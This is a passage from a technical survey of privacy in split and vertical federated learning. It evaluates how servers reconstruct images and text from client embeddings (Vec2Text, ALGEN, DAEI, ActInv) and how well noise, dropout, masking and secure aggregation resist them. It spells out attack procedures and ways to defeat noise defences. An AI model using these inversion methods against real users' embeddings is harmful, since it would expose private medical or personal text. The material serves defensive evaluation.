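The paper reports no attack designed against CausShield. In the URVFL attack, the server had similar data and received the protected embeddings while steering the encoder, but its decoder was trained on unprotected ones. An adaptive server could recolour its own images, train an encoder with the same objective and fit a decoder to the resulting embeddings. Until someone tries this, it is hard to say how much protection would remain.

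### Dropout when fine-tuning an image generator

Wang and colleagues study users who fine-tune Stable Diffusion on a few of their own pictures, with the client running the first part of the model. The server usually has the public weights the client started from, and fine-tuning changes them only slightly. In their tests, an attack using the public weights worked about as well as one using the client's current weights.

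Stable Diffusion first compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called latents. The defence sets a random share of the latents to zero before they enter the main network. The client has to send the outputs of several blocks, which all depend on the latents, so zeroing values this early affects all of those outputs.

To choose what share to drop, the client first trains a decoder on its own pictures and measures the reconstruction error R. A lower error means more leakage, so the client drops more. The method as described corresponds to a drop rate of 1/(1 + e^R). This rate hardly adapts in practice, staying between 46% and 50% for errors from 0 to 0.17, roughly the range of the trained decoders in the tests.

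The measured protection was small and inconsistent:

| Data and protection | Error of trained decoder | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, none | 0.0639 | 0.415 |
| Brain scans, dropout | 0.0658 | 0.367 |
| Brain scans, Laplace noise | 0.1158 | 0.118 |
| Toy duck, none | 0.1674 | 0.318 |
| Toy duck, dropout | 0.1708 | 0.371 |
| Toy duck, Laplace noise | 0.2001 | 0.129 |

For the duck, the SSIM was higher with dropout than without it. These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that their defence prevents the extraction of critical features.

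The defence had little effect on utility or training time. On the brain scans, the CLIP score, which measures how well generated pictures match their text prompts, fell from 33.97 to 32.79, compared with 30.92 for Laplace noise. Training with the defence took 1.8% to 4% longer.

A stronger attack seems feasible. Wang and colleagues don't describe training the decoder with the same dropout, and its training pictures came from public collections such as FFHQ, which contains faces. The server also receives embeddings of each picture repeatedly, 100 times in the tests with the duck. At a dropout rate of 48%, a given latent has only a 2.5% chance of being zero in five embeddings in a row. A server that combined several embeddings of the same picture could therefore get information about nearly all of its latents.

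### Can the choice of layers protect the data?

Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024), in *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, argue that clients may need no special defence if they use dense layers, in which every output depends on every input. Suppose the hospital's encoder is one dense layer, so that it sends H = XW, where each row of X is a patient. Let U be a rotation. The rotated data XU with the weights UᵀW give

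(XU)(UᵀW) = XW,

which is the same set of embeddings.

The two sets of embeddings also stay identical during training. If the server returns the gradient G, the hospital changes W by a multiple of XᵀG. With the rotated data, the change is the same multiple of UᵀXᵀG, so the updated weights still equal Uᵀ times those trained on the original data. A server that sees only the embeddings therefore can't tell whether the data are X or XU. The match is exact for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, which scales each weight's step separately. Semenov and colleagues extend the result to a malicious server that knows the starting weights, if the client first applies a secret, fixed rotation to its data.

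The argument assumes that the server knows nothing about the distribution of the data, which is rarely true. For example, a column of yes-or-no answers contains only two values, but rotation usually mixes it with other columns, so the result contains many. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can use such differences to undo a rotation if the original columns are independent and not normally distributed.

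A few known records would help the server even more. Suppose the hospital's data has 20 columns and the server knows 20 patients' full records. Once the weights stop changing, the server can normally solve H = XW for the weights W, including the effect of any secret rotation. If the embedding has at least 20 numbers, the server can then usually recover every other patient's record.

Real encoders have more layers, and for these Semenov and colleagues offer a hypothesis but no proof. They suggest that published attacks succeed because the tested clients had only convolutional layers. A convolutional layer can't absorb an arbitrary rotation, because most entries in its matrix must be zero.

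Their experiments partly support the rotation argument. Against a client with one dense layer, UnSplit matched the embeddings almost perfectly but produced the wrong pictures, as predicted. However, they couldn't fully reproduce UnSplit's published results for deeper splits, even with convolutional clients, so they compared single-layer clients.

Feature-space hijacking also failed against dense clients, even when the attacker switched to dense networks. The theory can't explain this, because that attacker has public pictures similar to the client's. The attacker's training collapsed and produced the same few pictures for whole classes of input, which another training method might avoid. Vision transformers also contain dense layers, and both Lei and colleagues and Leggio and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the transformers' embeddings. Those attackers had the encoder or could run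 it, so dense layers offer little protection once the server has a copy of the encoder.

Switching to dense layers lowered accuracy only slightly on simple images, from 98.7% to 98.4% on MNIST and from 89.2% to 88.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On CIFAR-10, a network built from dense layers reached 89.3%, while a convolutional one reached 93.6%.

### Why a client might still use these methods

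The alternatives can greatly reduce accuracy or slow training. *CausShield* reports CIFAR-100 accuracy of 62.2% without protection, 56.9% with CausShield, 55.6% with ResSFL and 53.4% with Soteria, but only 38.8% with Laplace noise at a stated epsilon of 1.5. Homomorphic encryption can make training more than a thousand times slower. By contrast, Semenov and colleagues report that ResSFL's simulated attacker adds 27% more computation, and LightSplit needs only one extra matrix multiplication per batch on the client. LightSplit also cuts traffic by a factor of 8 to 32, so a client with a slow connection might want it even if it gave no privacy.

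These methods also increase the work an attack takes. A curious employee who ran a published attack on stored embeddings might get nothing useful, and to succeed would have to learn about the defence, collect suitable data and train new networks. That may be enough protection for data that has modest value or soon stops being sensitive. It is a weaker defence for medical records, because the server's operator can keep the embeddings until someone publishes a better attack.

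A client can also combine a transformation with differential privacy, as Cihangiroglu and colleagues suggest for cases that need a formal guarantee. That guarantee holds even if an attacker completely defeats the transformation.

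## Noise on text embeddings

Clients send embeddings of text to a server mainly in three settings:

- In shared retrieval, a client stores embeddings of its documents in an online database, which finds the passages closest in meaning to a question. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, consider an honest-but-curious attacker who can read that database.
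- In split fine-tuning, a client and a server train a split language model on the client's text.
- In split inference, they use a finished split model to answer the client's prompts.

A split language model sends one vector for every token (a word or part of a word), whereas a retrieval system usually stores one vector for a whole passage. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the per-token vectors as a richer target because an attacker can work out the text one position at a time.

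### From a near match to the exact words

Text is hard to protect because it is discrete. If an attacker estimates a patient's blood pressure as 141.7, the true value could be 139 or 144. But a token comes from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker with a rough estimate of its vector can pick the nearest token, which is often the right one. An attacker who can run the encoder can also check any guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the target.

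Trying every text is impossible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴⁴ texts of 32 tokens. Vec2Text, which Morris, Kuleshov, Shmatikov and Rush introduced in 2023, instead improves a single guess step by step:

1. A trained model reads the target embedding e and writes a first guess.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder, which gives the embedding ê.
3. A second trained model, the corrector, reads e, ê, the difference e − ê and the words of the guess, and writes a better text.
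4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the main tests. It can also keep several candidate texts at each step.

Seputis, Li and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025). The table shows results for 32-token passages embedded with GTR, a public text encoder. BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, and identical texts score 100.

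| Stage | BLEU, 2023 | BLEU, repeated | Exact matches, 2023 | Exact matches, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 31.9 | 31.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 49.4 | 0% | 1% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 84.6 | 41% | 59% |
| 50 corrections, several candidates | 97.3 | 98.5 | 92% | 94% |

The replication used the trained models that the 2023 team published, so it confirms how well those models work but not how easily someone else could train them.

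It also found that the attack did best on texts of the length it was trained for. The attack recovered only 8% of 81-token passages exactly when they were embedded with an OpenAI encoder. On biomedical texts of about 127 tokens, BLEU was 8.6, compared with 22.8 in the original study. But short secrets were at risk even when they had no meaning. The attack recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones.

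Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate worked against Vec2Text, and so did rounding each coordinate to 8 bits. On one collection, rounding cut the BLEU score of the recovered text from 59.1 to 19.0 without making retrieval worse. However, a rounded embedding of 768 numbers still has 6,144 bits, far more than the roughly 480 needed to encode 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. The attack probably failed because it had never seen rounded vectors, and Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker could train on them.

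### Attacks with little training data

Vec2Text needs a new model for each encoder. Training one took five million text-embedding pairs and two days on four GPUs, according to *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025). Two attacks from 2025 avoid most of this work.

In *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025), the attacker uses public text to train a decoder that turns embeddings from the attacker's own encoder back into text. The attacker also needs a few leaked texts and the client's embeddings of them. The attacker embeds the same texts with their own encoder and uses ordinary least squares to find the matrix W that brings E_V·W closest to E_A, where the rows of E_V are the client's embeddings and the rows of E_A are the attacker's. Any other stolen embedding can then be multiplied by W and decoded.

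With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored between 38 and 46 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Vec2Text scored below 20 with the same amount of data, and random vectors scored 7.

With a single pair, the attack scored only about 10, which Chen and colleagues still describe as partly successful. The least-squares solution then turns every stolen embedding into a multiple of the same vector, so the decoder gets almost no information about the particular text.

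Secret rearrangements of the embedding gave little protection because the linear fit W can largely undo them. Shuffling the coordinates in a fixed order lowered ALGEN's score on one dataset only from 38.2 to 33.9.

ZSInvert, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, but the attacker must be able to run the encoder. A language model proposes likely next words for 30 partial sentences, and the attacker keeps the 30 extended sentences whose embeddings are closest to the target embedding. The attacker then repeats the search, prompting the language model for sentences similar to the best result. Finally, a correction model rewrites the candidates. The attacker trains this model once and can use it with any encoder. The attack takes about 90 seconds for one 32-token passage.

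ZSInvert recovers wording less exactly than Vec2Text, but it can still reveal the content. Its F1 score, which measures shared words regardless of order, was between 50 and 60. From the embedding of an email about printing a picture of St. Lucie County, it produced a garbled sentence containing "St Lucie", "printing", "picture" and "making the money". When asked whether the reconstructed emails leaked any information at all about the originals, GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% did.

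### Recovery and accuracy under noise

Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to embeddings from four encoders and measured ZSInvert's F1 score:

| Encoder | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 61.7 | 60.2 | 30.3 |
| GTE | 50.4 | 49.6 | 30.0 |
| GTE-Qwen | 53.0 | 54.3 | 37.8 |
| GTR | 52.3 | 53.8 | 32.2 |

Noise of 0.01 had almost no effect on the attack. Noise of 0.1 cut the attack's F1 score by 29% to 51%. Some of the remaining score may not reflect recovered text, because unrelated English sentences also share common words. But noise of 0.1 also made the embeddings useless for search. In the original Vec2Text experiments with GTR, a standard measure of search quality stayed around 0.3 with noise of 0.01 and fell to about zero with 0.1.

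These noise levels also offer no meaningful differential privacy. For embeddings of length 1 and a delta of 0.00001, the formula given earlier for Gaussian noise gives an epsilon of about 21,000 for noise of 0.01 and about 300 for noise of 0.1.

Classification can tolerate more noise than search. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on noisy OpenAI embeddings to judge whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another.

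| Noise | Reviews: ROUGE-L | Reviews: accuracy | Sentence pairs: ROUGE-L | Sentence pairs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 92.0% | 38.2 | 74.5% |
| 0.01 | 17.6 | 90.0% | 35.6 | 67.0% |
| 0.05 | 9.4 | 82.5% | 20.6 | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 71.0% | 18.7 | 44.0% |
| Random vectors | 6.6 | 56.5% | 12.4 | 40.5% |

With noise of 0.05, the attack on film reviews did little better than on random vectors, while accuracy fell by 9.5 points. The same noise removed most of the classifier's ability to compare sentences, which depends on finer differences in meaning. Each test used only 200 examples, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. For a coarse task such as sentiment, the figures from Chen and colleagues suggest that noise can stop ALGEN with a moderate loss of accuracy, although they conclude that no defence works. A stronger attack might recover more from the same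 vectors.

### Attacking embeddings known to be noisy

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for noisy embeddings. The attacker never sees a clean embedding, because the encoder adds noise to every embedding it returns, including those returned for the attacker's own queries.

Vec2Text does badly here because it compares two noisy vectors, the target and the embedding of its guess. The noise in their difference has twice the variance of the noise in either vector. With 768 coordinates and a noise standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate, the noise in the difference has a typical length of 0.39, compared with 0.28 for one vector. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks, and the corrector eventually responds mostly to noise.

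The new attack, DAEI, first passes both vectors through a denoiser, a network h that estimates the clean embedding. Training a denoiser normally requires clean examples. Wang and colleagues avoid this with Stein's unbiased risk estimate. For a noisy vector y with d coordinates and noise of standard deviation σ, they minimise

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ².

The divergence, div h(y), adds up how much each output coordinate changes when the matching input coordinate changes. On average, the expression equals the squared distance between the denoiser's output and the clean vector, although the clean vector doesn't appear in it. For example, if a denoiser returns y unchanged, the first term is 0 and the divergence is d, so the expression equals dσ², the average squared length of the noise.

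The table shows the results for GTR with noise of 0.01.

| Attack | Embeddings attacked | BLEU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | Clean | 62.5 | 86.6 |
| Vec2Text, trained on clean embeddings | Noisy | 13.5 | 50.1 |
| Vec2Text, trained on noisy embeddings | Noisy | 19.2 | 58.1 |
| ZSInvert | Noisy | 1.3 | 15.0 |
| DAEI | Noisy | 48.8 | 77.2 |

Noise that had seemed to stop Vec2Text left most of the words recoverable. DAEI's BLEU was still 39.7 when the noise was 0.02, twice the level used in training. It also reached a BLEU of 48.7 on medical exam questions, a kind of text it hadn't trained on. The first version of the denoiser removed only about 29% of the squared error, so a modest improvement in the vectors made a large difference to the text.

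The ZSInvert result deserves little weight. Its F1 score of 15.0 is far below the 53.8 that Zhang and colleagues reported for the same encoder and noise level, so the two teams probably ran the attack differently.

Many real servers would have an easier task than DAEI. If the client uses a public encoder, the server can compute any number of clean embeddings, add its own noise, and train a denoiser on the pairs.

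### Metric differential privacy

Strong local differential privacy makes any two texts hard to tell apart, even if they have nothing in common. Metric differential privacy asks for less when texts are far apart. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for all inputs x and x′ and every set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the inputs. If every pair of different inputs is at distance 1, this is ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0. *Guiding Text-to-Text Privatization by Syntax* (2023) traces the idea to location privacy, where a service may learn roughly where a user is but not the exact spot. For text, it could hide whether a letter describes a stage II or a stage III tumour, while still revealing that the letter is about cancer.

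The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on distance as well as epsilon. Suppose embeddings have length 1 and ε is 10:

| Distance between two texts | Exponent ε · d | Highest accuracy in telling them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 2 (the maximum) | 20 | practically 100% |

An ordinary epsilon of 10 limits the exponent to 10 for every pair, so the same number means different things under the two definitions. The guarantee also depends on the units, because if the encoder produced vectors ten times as long, every exponent in the table would be ten times as large for the same epsilon. *Differentially Private GraphRAG* (2026) therefore requires any value of epsilon to be stated with the distance measure and its scale.

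Longer texts weaken the guarantee when the client adds noise to each word separately. *A Collocation-based Method for Addressing Challenges in Word-level Metric Differential Privacy* (2024) defines the distance between two sentences as the sum of the distances between their words. If two sentences differ in 20 words by a distance of 1 each, an epsilon of 1 allows the probability of a given output to differ between them by a factor of up to e^20.

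*DP-MIND* (2026) protects a vector under Euclidean distance by adding noise z with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε‖z‖). The client picks a random direction for the noise and draws its length from a gamma distribution whose average is the number of coordinates divided by ε. With 768 coordinates and ε = 10, the noise is on average about 77 times as long as an embedding of length 1.

Researchers therefore tend to use large values of epsilon. *Sentence-level Privacy for Document Embeddings* (2022) found that word-level noise gave fairly good accuracy only at an epsilon of about 30 or more, which would count as weak privacy even under the ordinary definition. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) reports poor reconstructions even at an epsilon of 75. At that epsilon, the exponent can reach 150 for vectors of length 1, so the evidence that very different texts are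 protected from being told apart has to come from the tests.

Chen and colleagues also tested metric differential privacy against the ALGEN attack. On film reviews with an epsilon of 12, the attack on OpenAI embeddings scored 6.0 on ROUGE-L, compared with 6.6 for random vectors. They count this as a failed defence because the attack kept more than a quarter of its original score, but random vectors also score above that threshold.

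The reported accuracy of 94.5%, slightly higher than without noise, would make the defence nearly ideal, but it is hard to reconcile with noise drawn in the usual way. These embeddings have 1,536 coordinates, so such noise would be about 128 times as long as the embedding. Even if all positive reviews shared one embedding and all negative reviews had its exact opposite, a classifier given a single noisy vector could be right only about 62% of the time. Perhaps the classifier was tested on clean vectors, or the noise had a different scale. The accuracy and the recovery score may not have been measured under the same protection.

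### Choosing the direction of the noise

*TextCrafter* (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) trains a network to choose noise that disrupts reconstruction while leaving the embedding useful. Training rewards the network for keeping the embedding close to the original and to the average of a group of embeddings, and for preventing a classifier from detecting personal information. The client then removes the part of the noise that lies along a learned direction and scales the rest to a fixed length.

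In tests on four classification datasets, Vec2Text's reconstructions scored below 3 BLEU when TextCrafter protected the embeddings. Accuracy was 74.5% to 79%, compared with 63% to 73% for Gaussian noise of 0.1 and 86% to 98.5% without protection. TextCrafter moved each embedding by 2.5, and Gaussian noise of 0.1 moves a 768-number embedding by about 2.8, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Choosing the direction of the perturbation made accuracy 6 to 12 points higher than with Gaussian noise, but it was still at least 11 points lower than without protection.

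Tang and colleagues call the length of the noise a privacy budget and write it as ε, but it isn't a differential privacy parameter. They prove that each embedding moves by exactly that length. This doesn't limit what an attacker can learn, since moving every embedding by the same vector would meet the same condition, and the attacker could subtract that vector. They tested only one attack, Vec2Text. An attacker who trained on protected embeddings, as in DAEI, might do much better.

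A client can also keep the document's embedding out of the database. Feng and colleagues have a language model write questions that each document answers, and store the embeddings of those questions instead. An attacker who knew the method recovered about a third of the words on average, and search worked about as well as without protection. But a question such as "How is HIV treated during pregnancy?" may already reveal the sensitive part of a medical letter.

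### Activations from split language models

For split language models, the server often has the client's layers because they come from a public model. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to attack split inference. Its attack, ActInv, applies the search for a matching input described earlier to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens. It adjusts all the vectors together, then replaces each with the nearest token in the vocabulary.

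On messages between patients and doctors averaging 112 tokens, the attack recovered at least 98% of the tokens for every Qwen3 model tested and 92% to 99% for the Falcon3 models. Fan, Wang and colleagues point to a proof that, for almost all language models of this type, different texts give different activations, so only one text fits perfectly if there is no noise. The proof doesn't establish how much noise would be needed to make other texts fit equally well.

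They report that ActInv still gives accurate reconstructions under Gaussian noise, and that noise in carefully chosen directions disrupts it more than the same amount of random noise. Neither kind of noise would hide the model's answer, which the server generates in this setup and which may reveal much of the question.

Fine-tuning gives the server gradients as well as activations. In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) split GPT-2, a small language model, after the sixth layer and fine-tuned it on 32-token passages. Their attacker had only the public version of the client's layers. This is usually enough for the attack because fine-tuning changes the weights very little, as *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains.

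| What the attacker used | Tokens recovered | Whole passages recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 94.2% | 13.7% |
| Activations and gradients | 97.4% | 37.8% |
| The same, with the fine-tuned client layers | 98.3% | 58.6% |

The gradients help recover tokens because the label at each position is the next token, so the gradient at that position contains information about that token. A small gain in accuracy per token makes a large difference to how many passages are recovered in full, since all 32 tokens must be right. Adding noise to the gradients, at a tenth of their typical size, left token recovery at 97.3%.

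Another defence blended each activation with one from an earlier batch. It cut the recovery of whole passages to 1.5% or less, but the attacker still recovered 83% to 91% of the tokens and 48% to 66% of the names, so whole-passage recovery alone is a poor measure of privacy. The defence also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 27% to 32%.

A formal guarantee for activations requires a lot of noise. If the client clips each token's activation to length 1, replacing a whole 112-token prompt could move the combined activations by about 21. An epsilon of 8 would then require noise with a standard deviation of about 14.6 per coordinate, compared with 1.38 for a single vector. Hiding only one word may not need much less noise, because changing an early word can alter every activation after it.

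The client can avoid that problem by randomising the words before they enter the model. SanText, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey, replaces words at random, choosing substitutes with similar embeddings more often. The privacy guarantee for the altered text also covers any activations computed from it. However, the privacy loss adds up over the words, and the model has to answer a prompt in which some words are wrong.

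## Secure aggregation and multiparty computation, with and without noise

Noise strong enough to hide a single embedding often makes it useless for predictions. But the server usually needs only a result computed from the hospital's and the bank's embeddings together. In secure aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the parties' vectors. In other kinds of multiparty computation, several servers compute a result from data that none of them can read. These protocols hide the inputs, but the result can still reveal information about them, so some systems also add noise. These systems can use less noise than a client that sends its embedding openly, because no other party sees an individual embedding.

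### Masks that cancel

Suppose an insurer joins the hospital and the bank. For one coordinate of one patient's embedding, rounded to a whole number, the hospital has 5, the bank 9 and the insurer 2. Each pair of parties shares a secret random number, called a mask. One party adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it from its own, with all arithmetic modulo 100.

| Party | Value | Masks | Message to the server |
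|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5 | + 37 (with the bank), + 81 (with the insurer) | 23 |
| Bank | 9 | − 37 (with the hospital), + 64 (with the insurer) | 36 |
| Insurer | 2 | − 81 (with the hospital), − 64 (with the bank) | 57 |

The server adds the three messages and gets 116, which is 16 modulo 100. This is the correct sum of 5, 9 and 2 because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Each message by itself is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the party's value, so it reveals nothing about that value.

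The modulus is essential. If the hospital sent the plain sum of its value and two masks between 0 and 99, the server could infer from a message of 203 that the value was at least 5, since the masks add up to at most 198.

Each pair of parties agrees on a secret seed once instead of exchanging every mask. Both feed the seed to the same pseudorandom generator, which produces a fresh mask for every coordinate of every embedding. The secrecy is therefore cryptographic and depends on the generator. Masking adds very little computation or traffic, but this simple version fails if a party drops out. Without the insurer's message, the masks it shares with the other parties don't cancel, and the server gets a random number.

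The server's model also has to work with a sum. Many models instead concatenate the embeddings and multiply them by a weight matrix, but the result, W_H z_H + W_B z_B, is also a sum. Each party can therefore compute and mask its own product if it holds its own part of the matrix.

### One exact sum for each record

In ordinary federated learning, the sum mixes updates from many people's records. In vertical federated learning, the server learns a separate sum for each record (Tran, Castiglia and colleagues, 2025, *PBM-VFL*), and every part of that sum describes the same patient.

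Masking hides what each party contributed, but the server may still be able to recover the patient's record from the sum of the embeddings. Suppose the hospital has 20 columns and the bank has 10, and each uses a linear encoder that produces 64 numbers. The sum gives the server 64 equations in 30 unknowns, so a server that knows both encoders can normally solve for the whole record. With deeper encoders, the server can attack the sum as it would any other embedding, because two encoders whose outputs are added form one larger encoder for the joined record.

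Secure aggregation sometimes fails to hide individual contributions. If the hospital and the bank are the only parties and the bank runs the server, the bank can subtract its own embedding from the sum and recover the hospital's exactly. With more parties, the server needs help from all the others to isolate the hospital's embedding. It could also invent those other parties in a Sybil attack, which *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) lists among the weaknesses of cryptographic aggregation. Such an attack is easier among millions of anonymous phones than in a group of named institutions.

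The sum can also expose one party without any collusion. If the bank's and the insurer's embeddings hardly differ from patient to patient, the server sees the hospital's embedding plus a nearly constant vector, and an attack on the hospital's data will work almost as well as it would without secure aggregation.

Masking is more useful when the sum combines data from different people. The system of Zaland and colleagues, described earlier, needs another party to average embeddings from at least three clients. Masks could make that party unnecessary.

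### Noise from coin tosses

Exact sums leak information about the parties' data, so the parties can add noise before masking. Each party needs to add only part of the noise, since the server sees only the total. Gaussian noise is hard to use here because masking works on whole numbers in a fixed range, while Gaussian noise is fractional and unbounded. Rounding the noise and letting it wrap around when it falls outside the range distorts the average.

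Chen, Özgür and Kairouz (2022), in *The Poisson binomial mechanism for secure and private federated learning*, replaced added noise with coin tosses, whose total has a known maximum. PBM-VFL applies their method to embeddings. With M parties, each coordinate goes through the following steps:

1. Party m limits its coordinate x_m to the range from −C to C and computes a probability, p_m = 1/2 + βx_m/C. The parameter β is at most 1/4.
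2. It tosses a coin b times, with probability p_m of heads each time, and counts the heads. This count is q_m.
3. The parties mask their counts, and the server learns only the total, q̂.
4. The server estimates the sum of the coordinates as (C/(βb)) · (q̂ − bM/2).

The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is at most C²M/(4β²b). Increasing β or b makes the sum more accurate but reduces privacy.

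With four parties, b = 16, β = 0.1 and C = 1, a party whose coordinate is 0.5 tosses a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. If the four parties get 35 heads in their 64 tosses, the server estimates the sum as (1/1.6) × (35 − 32), or about 1.9. The true sum must lie between −4 and 4, and the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of 2.5, so the estimate for one patient is very rough.

Each party's own tosses add noise with a standard deviation of only 1.25, but the combined noise of 2.5 protects every party. This protection weakens if parties collude. If the other three gave their counts to the server, only the hospital's own noise of 1.25 would protect its embedding. Tran, Zachariah and colleagues (2024), in *A Differentially Private Blockchain-Based Approach for Vertical Federated Learning*, use the same coin tosses without masks, since the parties post their counts on a shared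 ledger where all can check the addition. Each party therefore has only its own noise to protect it, even without collusion.

The masking must again use modular arithmetic, this time with a modulus larger than the greatest possible total. Chen and colleagues specify this step, but the description of masking in PBM-VFL omits it, so an implementation that followed that description literally would leak a little information about extreme counts.

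### Accuracy and traffic on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues divided each CIFAR-10 photograph into quadrants and gave one to each of four parties. Each party encoded its quadrant with a ResNet-18 and sent an embedding of 16 numbers. With b = 16, test accuracy was almost the same as without protection, and much higher than when each party added Gaussian noise to its own embedding and sent it without masking.

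The comparison with local noise is too favourable to PBM-VFL. At b = 16 and β = 0.1, each party in the local version added noise with a variance of 50. By a Gaussian approximation, a variance of 6.25 would have protected each party as well as the coin tosses did. The noise in the sum of four embeddings would then have had a standard deviation of 5, twice that of PBM-VFL, instead of the 14 in the experiment. Sharing the noise does help, but a fair test would probably show a smaller advantage.

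The table shows how long training took to reach 80% accuracy on the training data. The last column is a rough estimate of epsilon for one party's part of one record, with a delta of 0.00001. This estimate isn't from the paper.

| b | β | Epochs | Traffic (MB) | Estimated epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | Never reached 80% | – | – |
| 4 | 0.1 | 411 | 4,570 | 680 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 54 | 600 | 240 |
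| 8 | 0.05 | Never reached 80% | – | – |
| 8 | 0.1 | 64 | 725 | 250 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 38 | 430 | 320 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 442 | 5,110 | 730 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 41 | 470 | 310 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 30 | 345 | 470 |
| No protection | – | 21 | 4,300 | – |

Tran and colleagues conclude that PBM-VFL can cut traffic substantially, but their figure of 4,300 MB for unprotected training seems to be ten times too large. With protection, a party sends each coordinate as a small whole number instead of a 32-bit number, but the server still returns 32 bits for it. An unprotected epoch should therefore use less than twice the traffic of a protected one. It does in the paper's results for movement-sensor data, but in the table with the 4,300 MB figure it uses 18 times as much.

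Compared with the unprotected figure of 430 MB, the run with b = 16 and β = 0.1 used about 10% more traffic because it took nearly twice as many epochs. Only the setting with b = 16 and β = 0.15 reduced traffic, by about 20%.

### How much privacy the coin tosses give

The main text of PBM-VFL describes privacy in terms of b and β and gives no epsilon for these runs. The theorem behind them bounds the privacy loss only up to an unspecified constant, C₀. In the notation used earlier for Gaussian noise, the total cost after E epochs with embeddings of P numbers is

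ρ = C₀ · E · P · b · β² / M.

A Gaussian approximation supplies the missing constant. Chen and colleagues calculated the exact loss numerically and found that it approaches that of Gaussian noise as b grows. If the hospital's part of one record changes, each of its 16 coordinates can move by 2, so the sum can move a distance of 2 × √16 = 8. With noise of 2.5, one release costs 8²/(2 × 2.5²) = 5.12, and 41 epochs cost 210. The conversion formula from the discussion of Gaussian noise then gives

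ε = 210 + 2√(210 × ln 100,000) ≈ 308.

This corresponds to C₀ = 8. Even if C₀ were 1, epsilon would be about 60. Either value allows an attacker to be right almost every time. To reduce epsilon to 8 over 41 epochs, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 35, on a sum that can't exceed 4.

Noisier settings don't lower the total epsilon, because training then takes more epochs. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 at b = 16 cuts the epsilon added per epoch to a quarter, but the number of epochs rises from 41 to 442, so the estimated total more than doubles. The accuracy comparison used 600 epochs, which at b = 16 and β = 0.1 would give an epsilon of about 3,400.

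Tran and colleagues rightly don't count random batches as extra privacy. They leave reconstruction attacks and privacy audits to future work, so they have no test results to make up for the weak guarantee. The remaining protection comes mainly from the cryptographic masks, and it has all the limits of a sum over one patient.

The server holds the labels from the start, so they are not protected from it. For each record, the parties also receive a gradient that depends on the label, so they may be able to infer the label.

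### Can the guarantee cover a whole table?

Tran and colleagues aim to provide what they call feature privacy, which treats two datasets as neighbours if they differ in everything one party holds, across all records. The server should then be unable to tell whether the hospital used its real table or a completely different one. This requirement is much stricter than hiding one patient's columns.

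The proof bounds the privacy loss from the noisy sum for a single patient, then extends the bound to the whole table by parallel composition. Under this rule, the total privacy loss from several releases that come from separate records is only the largest of the individual losses. The rule is valid when neighbouring datasets differ in one record, because only one release can then change. If the hospital's entire table changes, every release can change, and the losses add up. For 10,000 patients, the privacy loss ρ could be 10,000 times the value in the theorem.

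Suppose the server wants to know which of two tables the hospital used, and one coordinate of the hospital's embeddings averages 0.25 higher with the first table than with the second. Differential privacy has to hold even if the server knows all the other parties' values, so we can assume the server subtracts them. The noise in one patient's sum is 2.5, ten times the difference, but averaging 10,000 sums reduces it to 0.025, a tenth of the difference. The server can then pick the right table almost with certainty after one epoch.

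The argument in the proof supports a guarantee for one party's columns in a single record, which the table's estimates measure. Protecting all of Anna's data across the four parties is harder because the sum could move four times as far. That multiplies the privacy loss by 16 and gives an epsilon of about 3,800 for the 41-epoch run.

### Computing on secret shares

Training in PBM-VFL requires the server to see a sum for each patient. Three servers can instead train on secret shares, so that nobody sees any individual patient's sum, prediction or gradient.

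To share the number 7 modulo 100, the hospital picks two random numbers, say 31 and 58, and computes a third, 18, so that the three add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. In replicated secret sharing, each server receives two of the three shares:

| Server | Shares it holds | Missing share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58 and 18 | 31 |
| B | 18 and 31 | 58 |
| C | 31 and 58 | 18 |

Without the missing share, the hidden number could equally well be anything from 0 to 99. Any two servers together have all three shares and can recover the number.

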